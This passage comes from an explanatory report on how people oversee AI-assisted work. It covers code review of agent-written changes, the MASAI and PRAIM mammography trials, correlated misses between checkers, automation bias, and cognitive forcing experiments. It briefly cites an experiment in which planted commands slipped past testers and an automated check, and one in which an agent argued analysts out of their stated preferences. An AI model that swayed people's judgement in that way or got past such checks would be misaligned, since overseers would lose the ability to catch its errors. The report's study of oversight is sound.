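| Pull requests are too large more often | 60% | 13% |
| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| Authors are more often unable to explain a change | 49% | 26% |
| Reviewers more often do a less thorough job than they wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Code is subtly incorrect more often | 40% | 26% |
| Review feels less like a chance to mentor | 62% | 19% |
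| Review is less valuable for understanding the codebase | 43% | 38% |

The responses are recollections, and only about 9% of the people invited took part. Still, they do not seem to be a blanket complaint. Respondents saw no clear change in how often code broke the team's conventions, and said that code authors ignored their comments less often than before. Their answers about understanding the codebase were too evenly split to show a decline.

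Some of the change may be an improvement. About 71% of respondents said their reviews had shifted towards design and intent, partly because AI tools now catch many small faults. A senior engineer who no longer has to point out missing checks has more time to explain why the pricing system is fragile. But half said review had become less useful for learning new ways to code, while 28% disagreed.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation of how these effects are connected. The researchers used a language model to label 3,100 blog posts and Reddit threads, then built a theory from the results by hand. In their theory, heavier workloads make reviews shallower. Shallow reviews let more defects through and leave reviewers with a poorer understanding of the code, which makes the next review harder to do well. The researchers present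 this as a set of hypotheses drawn from practitioners' opinions online, and have not tested it.

In their data from public projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, more than half of the agent-written pull requests that projects accepted in mid-2025 had received no human review. By early 2026 the share had fallen to about 14%, the same as for human-written ones. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who reviewed the work was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for human-written ones. A sign-off rule would at least close this gap by involving someone who did not request the code.

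### Senior engineers as the bottleneck

Sign-off takes time from the people with the least to spare. For example, suppose a team has two senior engineers and eight others, who each submit five changes a week. If each review takes half an hour, each senior spends ten hours a week on sign-off. That is the top of the range reported by the median respondent in Newman and colleagues' survey. If AI doubles the number of changes, the seniors must either spend half their working week reviewing or cut each review to fifteen minutes.

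Reviewers' workload may grow faster than the number of changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. The extra rounds take time, whether they result from worse code or more careful reviewing.

Last Week in AWS, a commentary site, objected that mandatory peer review requires the people Amazon had been laying off. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, although it disputes that the cuts led to more outages. It is also hiring interns, who will need teaching. Platformer's *The CEO of AWS on why Amazon is hiring 11,000 interns* reports that Matt Garman, the head of AWS, considers junior employees as necessary as ever.

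Using AI to review the code has not obviously relieved the pressure. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 82% had used AI for reviews, and most thought it made their reviews better and faster. Yet people who used it found it no easier to keep up than those who didn't, perhaps because people with the longest queues were the most likely to try it. About 54% said AI comments missed important issues at least half the time. An AI reviewer may also overlook the same problems as the model that wrote the code.

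A company can instead limit which changes need a senior reviewer. Agarwal and colleagues propose that rules covering every change slow work down, while rules reserved for risky changes can speed it up because routine work no longer waits in the same queue. Amazon's reset took the second approach, concentrating on critical systems. The disputed rule would have selected changes by the author's rank and use of AI, which are poor guides to risk. Where AI helps with most code, nearly every junior engineer's change would need senior sign-off. Senior engineers' changes would be exempt, although one interviewee in Newman and colleagues' study said that reviewers could no longer relax with a reliable colleague's work and had to check everything as if an intern had written it.

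### What juniors learn from a sign-off

Accountability is a good argument for senior sign-off. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, told Fortune (2026) that reviewing code matters more than ever, since no regulator will accept "AI made a mistake" as an excuse. But sign-off can weaken the author's own sense of responsibility. Some of Newman and colleagues' interviewees described developers who submitted whatever the agent had produced and relied on reviewers to find the problems.

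Even a well-explained review comment may teach nobody if the junior engineer just pastes it into her agent. If she does this with the remark about the pricing system, the agent rewrites the page, the senior engineer approves it, and the shop avoids an error, but she may not have read the reason for the change. One interviewee who used to mentor through reviews said, "I'm just a pass through back to these LLMs".

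We don't know how much less juniors learn this way. The survey's comparisons come from people who were already developers before AI-assisted coding, so they mostly show how review feels to those doing the teaching. Only 8% of respondents started reviewing after AI-assisted coding arrived. Nobody seems to have tested whether junior engineers under a sign-off rule write better code on their own a year later, or whether their teams have fewer outages.

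The survey suggests how to make a sign-off more useful. When asked for the two most helpful remedies they had used or seen, 27% of respondents chose having authors review their own work before submitting it, and 26% chose giving reviewers more context on what the author intended. Only 11% chose assigning more people or hours. These answers are opinions, and the survey did not measure whether the remedies worked. Still, both leading remedies save the reviewer time, and authors have to understand a change before they can explain it in their own words.

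Another 19% chose writing down what experienced staff know about the code. Such notes remain available after their writers leave, and AI tools can use them both to write code and to review it. But the notes need to be kept up to date, as Amazon's wiki incident shows. An engineer who had worked on the system for years might have known to distrust the old page, but the AI tool presented its contents as current advice.

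## Two readers or one reader and AI: breast screening

Software companies seldom learn how many faults their reviewers miss. Breast screening programmes have a better idea of what their reviewers miss, because a missed cancer usually comes to light later and appears in a cancer registry. Many programmes also have two people check every scan, so they can measure what happens when AI does part of the second person's job.

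### How double reading works

In most European screening programmes, two radiologists, known as readers, examine each woman's mammograms (breast X-rays). If they disagree, a third reader or a consensus meeting decides whether to recall her for further tests. In the United States, a single reader is the norm, according to *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*.

A second reader finds extra cancers but also causes extra false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* examined 99,013 mammograms that two people had read without seeing each other's answers. The first readers recalled 2,928 women, of whom 616 (21%) had cancer. The second readers recalled another 612 women, of whom 82 (13%) had cancer.

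Two readers still miss some cancers. An interval cancer is one that appears between screening rounds, after a scan that seemed clear. Some are invisible on the earlier scan, but in past studies about 20–30% showed highly suspicious signs there. Interval cancers also tend to have a worse outlook than those found at screening, so their rate is an important measure of how well a programme works.

Double reading takes a lot of specialist time, mostly on healthy women, since screening finds about five cancers per thousand women. Many countries are short of breast radiologists.

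### Where the AI goes

AI systems for mammography learn from large collections of past scans to estimate how suspicious a new scan looks. A screening programme can use that estimate to assign one reader to low-risk scans and two to high-risk scans. The software can also mark suspicious areas for readers. Or it can show nothing until a reader clears a scan that it rated as highly suspicious, and then prompt the reader to look again.

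AI can also act as a reader. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). In a simulation, replacing the second reader with AI cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7%. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a study in which AI joined two radiologists who could not see its results. Scans above a set risk score went to the consensus meeting even if both radiologists had cleared them.

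### The MASAI trial

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI), in southwest Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard double reading. A computer assigned each woman to a group after her X-ray, so neither the women nor the staff who took the images knew who was in which group.

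In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans scoring 1 to 9 went to one reader, and scans scoring 10 went to two. Readers could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious areas, but readers first looked at the scan without the marks. The software flagged the riskiest 1% of scans, and readers were told to recall the women concerned unless the flag was obviously a false alarm. A radiologist always made the final decision.

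The researchers wanted the score to influence readers. They expected readers to raise fewer false alarms when they knew a scan was low-risk and to miss fewer cancers when they knew it was high-risk.

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) reports a safety analysis of the first 80,033 women in the trial. Readers found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without, and the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. The trial could have stopped early if detection in the AI group had fallen to 3 per 1,000. The AI group needed 46,345 readings, 44.3% fewer than the 83,231 in the other group. Lång and colleagues estimate that this would save one radiologist 4.6 months of work, at 50 scans an hour.

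The workload fell because 92% of the women in the AI group had scores below 10 and so needed only one reader. The 7% with a score of 10 accounted for 208 of the 244 cancers that readers found. The 244 don't include cancers that everyone missed. If the software gave a mammogram a score of 3 and the only reader missed a tumour in it, nobody would know until the woman developed symptoms or came to her next screening.

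*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported detection and workload for all the women. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detects, and specificity is the share of women without cancer whom it clears.

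| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported reading if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%. The rate was 12% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. AI-supported reading therefore met the criterion, but the trial does not establish that AI reduces interval cancers.

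The difference in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it overstates how many harmful misses the AI prevented. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. Readers with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer appeared during follow-up. All the extra cancers raise sensitivity. Some would probably have surfaced after the follow-up ended, and finding those early may help. Others might never have caused harm, and finding those leads only to needless treatment.

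Hernström and colleagues' results are fairly reassuring on this point. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes. The number of in situ cancers detected, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, rose from 45 to 68, but the number of lowest-grade ones, which are the least likely to become dangerous, did not increase.

MASAI tested the sorting, the scores and the marks together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from each. It also used one AI system, one make of X-ray machine and one reading centre, where nearly all of the 16 radiologists were experienced. A programme with less experienced readers might get different results.

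### Why PRAIM is weaker evidence

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a much larger study in Germany, in which 119 radiologists at 12 sites read the scans of 461,818 women. Two people still read every scan, so PRAIM did not test whether AI can replace a reader.

The software, made by the German company Vara, tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal". If a reader passed a scan that the software rated as highly suspicious, its "safety net" feature showed a warning and marked the suspicious area, and the reader had to confirm or change the decision. Readers in the AI group saw 2,233 of these warnings and accepted 1,077. Doctors later diagnosed 204 cancers among those accepted cases. Nobody yet knows how many of the 1,156 rejected warnings were correct. Readers also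 found 20 cancers in scans that the software had tagged as normal.

Eisemann and colleagues estimate that readers found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6%, with no increase in recalls. However, PRAIM did not assign scans at random. Radiologists chose for each scan whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software, and they could see the "normal" tag before they chose. Some used Vara's viewer to read the scans tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because it could enlarge all four images at once.

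Scans more likely to contain cancer therefore tended to end up in the comparison group. The researchers describe this as "severe selection bias" and had to change their analysis plan because of it. They gave the most weight to scans that were about equally likely to end up in either group, given who the readers were and how the software had tagged the scan.

Without that adjustment, the rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of about 8%, so more than half of the reported gain depends on the adjustment. It goes in the direction one would expect, and the researchers' checks support it. But it cannot account for everything that made a radiologist switch programs, such as noticing something odd in the image. MASAI avoids this problem because radiologists did not choose which scans got AI.

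PRAIM also has no results on interval cancers yet, and its authors include Vara staff. Its evidence for the safety net is more direct than its estimate of overall detection, because readers had already judged the scans normal when the safety net's warning appeared.

### When two checkers miss the same things

In MASAI, screening found more cancers in the AI group, even though most women in that group had one reader instead of two. Redundancy means having two or more people or systems check the same thing so that one can catch what another misses. Its value depends on how good each checker is and how often they miss the same things.

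Suppose two checkers each miss a share *m* of cancers, and let *r* be the correlation between their misses. A correlation of 0 means that one checker's miss gives no information about the other's, and a correlation of 1 means that they always miss the same cancers. The share that both miss is:

**P(both miss) = m² + r·m(1 − m)**

The first term is the share that two independent checkers would both miss. The rest is the covariance, which measures how much more often the actual checkers both miss than they would by chance. If a miss counts as 1 and a catch as 0, each checker's results have a variance of *m*(1 − *m*), and multiplying this by *r* gives the covariance.

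If each checker misses 20% of cancers, *m* is 0.2. With no correlation between their misses, 0.2² = 4% of cancers get past both checkers. If the correlation is 0.5, that share rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 12%. Out of 100 cancers, the first checker misses 20. A second checker that is equally accurate when working alone catches 16 of those if the correlation is 0, 8 if it is 0.5, and none if it is 1.

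Misses can be correlated because some tumours are hard for anyone to see, or because one checker knows what the other decided. If a radiologist sees that the AI has classed a scan as normal, she may look less closely or dismiss a doubt. She then misses more of the same tumours as the AI, so *r* rises and she adds less as a second check. Programmes can control who sees whose answer and when, though they have little control over how visible tumours are.

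A second checker can also add little because they are bad at the task. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, the testers' misses were only weakly correlated with the automated check's (about 0.09), but the testers caught too few commands to add much.

AI and radiologists seem to miss some of the same cancers, but far from all of them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian screening data, measured how often the software gave its highest risk score to scans from women with cancer. The older of two versions did so for 87.1% of the cancers that readers had found and 45.0% of the interval cancers. If the misses were independent, these percentages would be about the same. Even so, the software gave its highest score to nearly half of the interval cancers. Many healthy women also get a high score, so it doesn't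 count as a detection. In the NHS study, which counted detections, Google's system found 25% of interval cancers.

This suggests an explanation for MASAI's result. A radiologist and an AI may be less likely to miss the same cancers than two radiologists are, especially when one radiologist can see the other's answer. The trial did not test this explanation, and the AI's marks and risk scores may also have helped individual radiologists read more accurately.

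### Knowing the other answer

The second readers in both MASAI groups could see the first reader's assessment, as is usual in that region. *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues) compared this arrangement with blinded reading, in which readers cannot see each other's assessments, for 87,487 mammograms in the Netherlands. Sensitivity was 83% with blinded reading and 76% without it, though blinding led to 4.4 more recalls per 1,000 women. MASAI may therefore have compared AI with a less sensitive form of double reading than a programme could use.

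*Optimising breast cancer screening reading*, a much larger English study of 1,119,191 women, found less benefit from hiding the first reader's decision from the second. Second readers were more likely to recall a woman if they could see that the first reader had done so. But blinding them had no clear effect on how many cancers the programme found, and it slightly reduced recalls. A further review settled every disagreement and could catch false alarms, but a second reader who copied a recall prevented that review. The value of independent readers thus depends partly on how the programme handles their disagreements.

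AI can influence readers in the same way. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
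|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists' errors had been independent of the AI's, accuracy would have been about the same in both columns. Some of the gap could be because the mammograms with wrong suggestions were also harder to grade. A wrong grade also doesn't necessarily mean a missed cancer. The suggestions were wrong far more often than a working system's should be, which could exaggerate the problem but may also understate it, because frequent errors give radiologists reason to distrust the suggestions.

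In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers judged the same 20 brain scans with and without AI, so the scans read with AI were no harder than those read without it. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel), inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without AI. For very experienced readers, the share stayed at 63.3%. Experience protected readers much better than in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, although each experience group in the aneurysm study was small.

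Lång and colleagues considered whether AI had misled MASAI's readers in this way. They took the unchanged false-positive rate as a sign that it had not, but warned that people might rely too much on the AI as its reputation grew. The false-positive rate only shows whether readers followed the AI's false alarms. The greater danger in MASAI was that a lone reader, reassured by a low score, would miss a real tumour. The later results on interval cancers are better evidence about that danger, and they suggest that any such effect was too small to cancel out the benefits, at least over the 20 months in which the trial enrolled women.

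### Adding a second person

If AI sways one person, an obvious remedy is to add a second. In *Automation bias and errors*, Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested this in a simulated flying task. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA on the same experiment, 144 students took part, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. They had to follow a moving target, watch gauges and respond to events on a map. A computer aid announced most events but missed six and gave six wrong instructions. The students knew that the aid made mistakes and that the gauges and the map were always right.

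On average, participants missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than people working alone on either measure, although two independent monitors who each missed 31% of the events would together have missed only about 10%.

The set-up may have limited what the second student could contribute. Only the "pilot" could press the buttons, and the "co-pilot" had to work on 75 multiplication problems as well as monitor. The participants were also students rather than aircrew. Skitka mentions a parallel study in which two-person crews of professional pilots still relied too much on the automation, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

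Telling people to verify the aid's instructions did not reduce errors, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside each instruction. People whose training explained the typical mistakes followed 2.59 wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many events that the aid failed to announce, perhaps because it is easier to question an instruction than to notice that one is missing. A low risk score on a mammogram similarly gives the reader nothing specific to question.

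Hospitals have the same difficulty without any AI. Many require two nurses to check certain medicines before giving them to a patient. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses made an independent check in only 36 cases, or 1%. In 92.5%, the check was "primed", meaning one nurse had told the other something that could influence the result, such as a dose the first nurse had calculated.

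When the rules required a check, doses that were checked did not have a significantly lower error rate than doses that weren't. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per thousand doses. The study included too few independent checks to show whether they work.

The odds of an error were 29% lower when nurses chose to double-check a dose although the rules did not require it. Nurses may pay more attention to a check they have decided is necessary. But nurses who choose to do an extra check may also be more careful in general, and the study did not assign checks at random.

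Other research is no more conclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies and found too little evidence that two checkers make fewer errors than one. Of the three good-quality studies, one found a benefit, one found none, and the third measured only how often staff followed the rule. In *Nurses' Adherence to Double-Checking*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that a second check can fail because each nurse may leave the responsibility to the other, a junior nurse may hesitate to question a senior one, and interruptions or understaffing can turn the check into a formality. The same problems could arise under the EU AI Act's rule that two people must confirm certain identifications.

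Zhao and colleagues recommend requiring independent checks only in riskier situations and providing enough staff to do them properly. MASAI was consistent with the first recommendation in keeping the second reader for the scans with the highest scores, but that reader was not independent. A programme that combined this sorting with blinded reading might do better still.

### What happens to readers' skill

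No screening trial has measured how reading with AI changes what radiologists can do without it. MASAI shows that one way of organising the work produced better results than another, but *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) calls the effect on radiologists' abilities over time "a separate longitudinal question".

MASAI's design would have hidden such an effect. The same radiologists read scans for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which. If working with risk scores had made a radiologist worse at judging scans on her own, she would also have read less well in the sessions without AI. Readings would have been worse in both groups, so the comparison between them might have changed little.

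In the safety analysis, readers in the AI group saw cancers slightly more often than readers in the standard group, in little more than half as many readings. Two readers examined 208 of the cancers found in the AI group and one reader examined the other 36, making 452 readings of scans with a detected cancer. In the standard group, two readers examined each of the 203 cancers found, making 406. Readers in the AI group had less practice with normal scans, and they always knew the AI's score before deciding. Either could weaken their unaided judgement, as may have happened to the endoscopists who became worse at finding growths without AI, but spending fewer dull hours on normal scans could also keep them more alert.

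The effects of AI-assisted screening depend heavily on what a programme does with the time it saves. Twelve of MASAI's 16 radiologists read at least 5,000 scans a year. If all the radiologists stayed and shared the smaller workload equally, someone who used to read 5,000 would read about 2,800. If the programme employed fewer radiologists instead, each could read as many scans as before, but fewer people could run the service when the software failed.

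Single reading also gives radiologists fewer chances to learn from each other. When two people read a scan, each can discover that a colleague saw something different. Consensus meetings preserved some of these chances in MASAI, where about 4% of scans in each group went to a meeting. The trial allowed only radiologists with more than two years' experience to read scans alone. In a programme that used AI for everyone, new readers may lose more than experienced ones, because they would have fewer ordinary scans to read alongside an expert while they gained that experience.

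A programme could measure these effects by testing its readers without AI on a set of old mammograms with known outcomes, before it adopts the software and every year afterwards. Readers in a programme that has not adopted AI could take the same test for comparison.

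## Deciding before seeing the AI's answer: cognitive forcing experiments

Cognitive forcing designs make people think before they can see or accept an AI's answer. The term comes from medicine, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" interrupt a doctor who is about to settle on the obvious diagnosis. A radiologist who assesses a scan before seeing anyone else's opinion has her own view to compare with it. The lender's analyst would have one too if her software asked whether she thought the retailer could repay its debts before showing its recommendation.

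### The meal-planning experiment

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, brought cognitive forcing into research on AI-assisted decisions. They analysed answers from 199 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each question showed a picture of a meal. Participants had to pick the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, then a replacement that had fewer but tasted similar, each from a list of about ten.

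The researchers simulated the AI so they could control its mistakes. On a quarter of the scored questions, it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and suggested replacing one that was already low in them.

Some participants answered without AI. Others immediately saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation, which listed the ingredients the AI had recognised and estimated how much each of four replacements would cut carbohydrates and preserve the flavour. A variant also stated the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The three forcing designs delayed the same suggestion and explanation. One showed them only when people clicked a button, another had people give their own answer first and then decide whether to revise it, and the third made people wait 30 seconds.

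| | No AI | Plain explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made both choices correctly, all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Made both choices correctly when the AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

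Forcing reduced overreliance on the AI's choice of ingredient, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Forcing also did not improve accuracy across all questions, possibly because it led people to reject some good advice as well as bad. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing, compared with 72% with plain explanations. These are rough estimates, and so small a gap could be due to chance.

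The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that deciding first works better than waiting. The benefit may come from any interruption. Jessica, a contributor to a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University, suggested treating forcing as a baseline that cleverer explanations should have to beat, because it shows how much people improve just by paying attention.

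Buçinca and colleagues also reported that people disliked the designs that helped them most, but the average ratings support this only weakly. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but the differences in trust and in willingness to use the system frequently were too small to distinguish from chance. The clearer evidence is correlational. When the AI was wrong, people who liked and trusted their system more did worse.

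The benefit also depended on need for cognition, or how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI's advice was wrong, forcing raised the share of participants who made both choices correctly from 2% to 11% in the higher-scoring half. In the lower-scoring half, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both halves improved by similar amounts, though, on the easier measure of finding the right ingredient. The higher-scoring half were also the ones who liked forcing less than plain explanations.

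### When explanations reduce overreliance

An explanation should help people notice when the AI's reasoning is wrong, but Buçinca and colleagues argued that people rarely examine each one. Instead, people form a general impression of how competent the AI is, and the mere presence of an explanation can improve that impression. In the meal task, the AI's mistake was visible in its list of ingredients, which left out the most important one. But to notice the mistake, a participant had to compare the list with the picture, which was nearly as much work as answering the question herself.

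Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people do use explanations when checking the AI's answer takes little enough effort. In their account, overreliance is partly a choice, because people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain.

They tested this in five experiments in which 731 people solved mazes. Each maze had four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested the right one 80% of the time. It explained each suggestion by highlighting a path to the suggested exit, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong. The highlighting made no clear difference to overreliance in small and medium-sized mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were hard to solve alone but where the highlighted path was still fairly easy to follow.

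When the explanation was instead a list of directions such as "left, up, right", people relied on wrong suggestions about as much as they did with no explanation. In another version, the researchers coloured the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

People also followed fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than one cent. If the AI is wrong one time in five, a perfect check is worth an average of 10 cents per maze at the higher rate. At the lower rate it is worth a fifth of a cent, so little that skipping the check is reasonable.

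These results make the two positions easier to reconcile, since both predict that people will skip an explanation that takes as much effort to check as doing the task themselves. But the maze is a favourable case because a line through a wall proves the answer wrong, and few explanations at work contain such clear proof of an error. *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper on AI second opinions in medicine, describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the effect. With language models, a fluent explanation can itself mislead. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give these models in decisions, cites a finding by Steyvers and colleagues that explanations led users to overestimate the answers' accuracy.

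Links to sources may be more useful than explanations because they make checking easier. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes a study in which explanations increased trust in both right and wrong suggestions, while clickable sources discouraged people from accepting the wrong ones. The analyst could check a link to the note on store leases more easily than a paragraph arguing that the retailer's debts are manageable.

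Another idea is to give only part of an explanation, so that the person has to work out the rest. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) tested this with 264 people looking for the shortest path through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with a suggestion alone, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits the account of Vasconcelos and colleagues, since a partial explanation may omit the step that is wrong.

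### What people learn along the way

Making people do some of the reasoning may still help them learn. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) studied incidental learning, which is what people learn while doing something else. Participants compared two meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrates. Each answer depended on a single fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat.

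Participants met each fact in three different questions. They answered the first without help, had some form of help with the second, and answered the third without help again. The researchers measured learning as the share of the possible improvement that a person achieved:

**learning = (final score − first score) / (1 − first score)**

A rise from 50% to 75% would give 0.5. If the score fell, the researchers divided the change by the first score instead. They calculated the immediate benefit of the help the same way, using the second question in place of the third.

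The researchers ran a separate experiment for each form of AI help. In each, participants also answered some questions without AI and learned only whether they were right. The last column shows how each form of help compared with this condition.

| AI help | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation together | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and explanation | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
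| Explanation without a recommendation | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms of help improved the answers people gave at the time, but people learned more than those in the comparison condition only when the AI gave information without a recommendation. Someone who read that avocados are high in fat, for example, still had to work out which meal was the right answer. A repeat of this experiment with new participants gave the same result.

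Gajos and Mamykina had expected people to learn from deciding first as well. They think this failed because, once the recommendation appeared, people could accept or reject it without thinking about the reason. The order cannot be the whole problem, because people in another comparison also answered first and learned a good deal, scoring 0.35 in the experiment on deciding first. They read the same kind of explanation but were also told plainly whether they had been right. People may study a correction more carefully than a suggestion from an AI that might be wrong.

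An arrangement can therefore reduce errors without teaching people anything. In the meal-planning experiment, deciding first may have helped people stick to what they already knew without making them more capable in the future.

The learning result also has limits. The AI was always right, so the experiments cannot show what people learn from a false explanation. Participants took a median of six minutes and were not retested later. They were members of the public answering a quiz, and professionals might read explanations more carefully when the decision matters. As with forcing, people who enjoyed effortful thinking gained more from explanations without recommendations (0.39 against 0.26).

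### Newer experiments with language models

Research since 2021 has made forcing look less dependable. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants judged the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. *Who Does What?* cites evidence that forcing can worsen automation bias in some settings.

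Deciding first also protects people less from wrong advice if the AI can argue against their answer. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compared the AI's choice with another option. When people decided first and then read why their own choice was worse than the AI's, they followed wrong advice about as often as people who saw an ordinary explanation from the start. The researchers suspect that the personal rebuttal was persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of deciding first. A chatbot can produce such a rebuttal for any answer. In Anthropic's experiment with the fictional farm programme, analysts often gave up a preference they had stated when the agent argued against it.

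*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* points out that most of the earlier experiments used questions with one right answer. In open-ended writing, people can make other kinds of mistakes. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 34 people to write accurate answers to employees' questions, using a reference document and drafts from a language model, some of which contained invented facts. The forcing designs included having people read the document first and having them formulate their own answer first.

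Forcing improved the quality of the answers overall but did not significantly reduce the damage from the invented facts. Some people wrote a correct answer and then added the AI's text to it, even when the two conflicted. Participants couldn't do this in the meal task because they had to choose one ingredient. The analyst could easily make the same mistake by writing that the leases count as debt and then pasting in an AI paragraph whose figures leave them out.

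*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested forcing questions on 214 people who reviewed AI-written plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both, and a fourth did neither.

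People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, and Ghosh and colleagues recommend that design. People who considered changed steps accepted the most. But the only significant difference in overreliance was between these two groups, and neither differed significantly from the people who had no questions. The paper's further analysis of accuracy is hard to reconcile with these results, so it does not settle whether the questions helped. Participants rated the questions about changed steps as more helpful, even though that group accepted the most faulty drafts, so user preference is a poor basis for choosing between such designs.

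### Doctors who give their opinion first

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant test with professionals. Seventy clinicians diagnosed cases with a customised version of GPT-4 or with their usual resources. The AI gave its opinion before the clinician in one arrangement and after the clinician in the other. In both, it then wrote a synthesis of the two opinions, noting where they agreed and disagreed.

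Everett and colleagues report that accuracy was 85% when the AI went first, 82% when the clinician did, and 75% with the usual resources. Going first therefore gave clinicians no visible advantage in accuracy. According to *AI Consilium*, neither arrangement clearly beat the AI working alone.

One reason may be that the clinicians influenced the AI. The Brighter Side's *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds* describes a check of 58 cases from the trial. All three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48% of cases when the clinician went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. The researchers had instructed the AI to reason independently, but it could see what the clinician had written. This made its opinion less useful as a second check.

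*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) describes the same problem and includes instructions for a chatbot to ask clinicians whether they want to share their reasoning before it begins. If they decline, the chatbot analyses the case on its own. A stricter design would record the clinician's opinion but hide it from the AI until both had answered. The analyst can do this without special software by writing down her view and leaving it out of her prompt.

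### Where the extra effort is worthwhile

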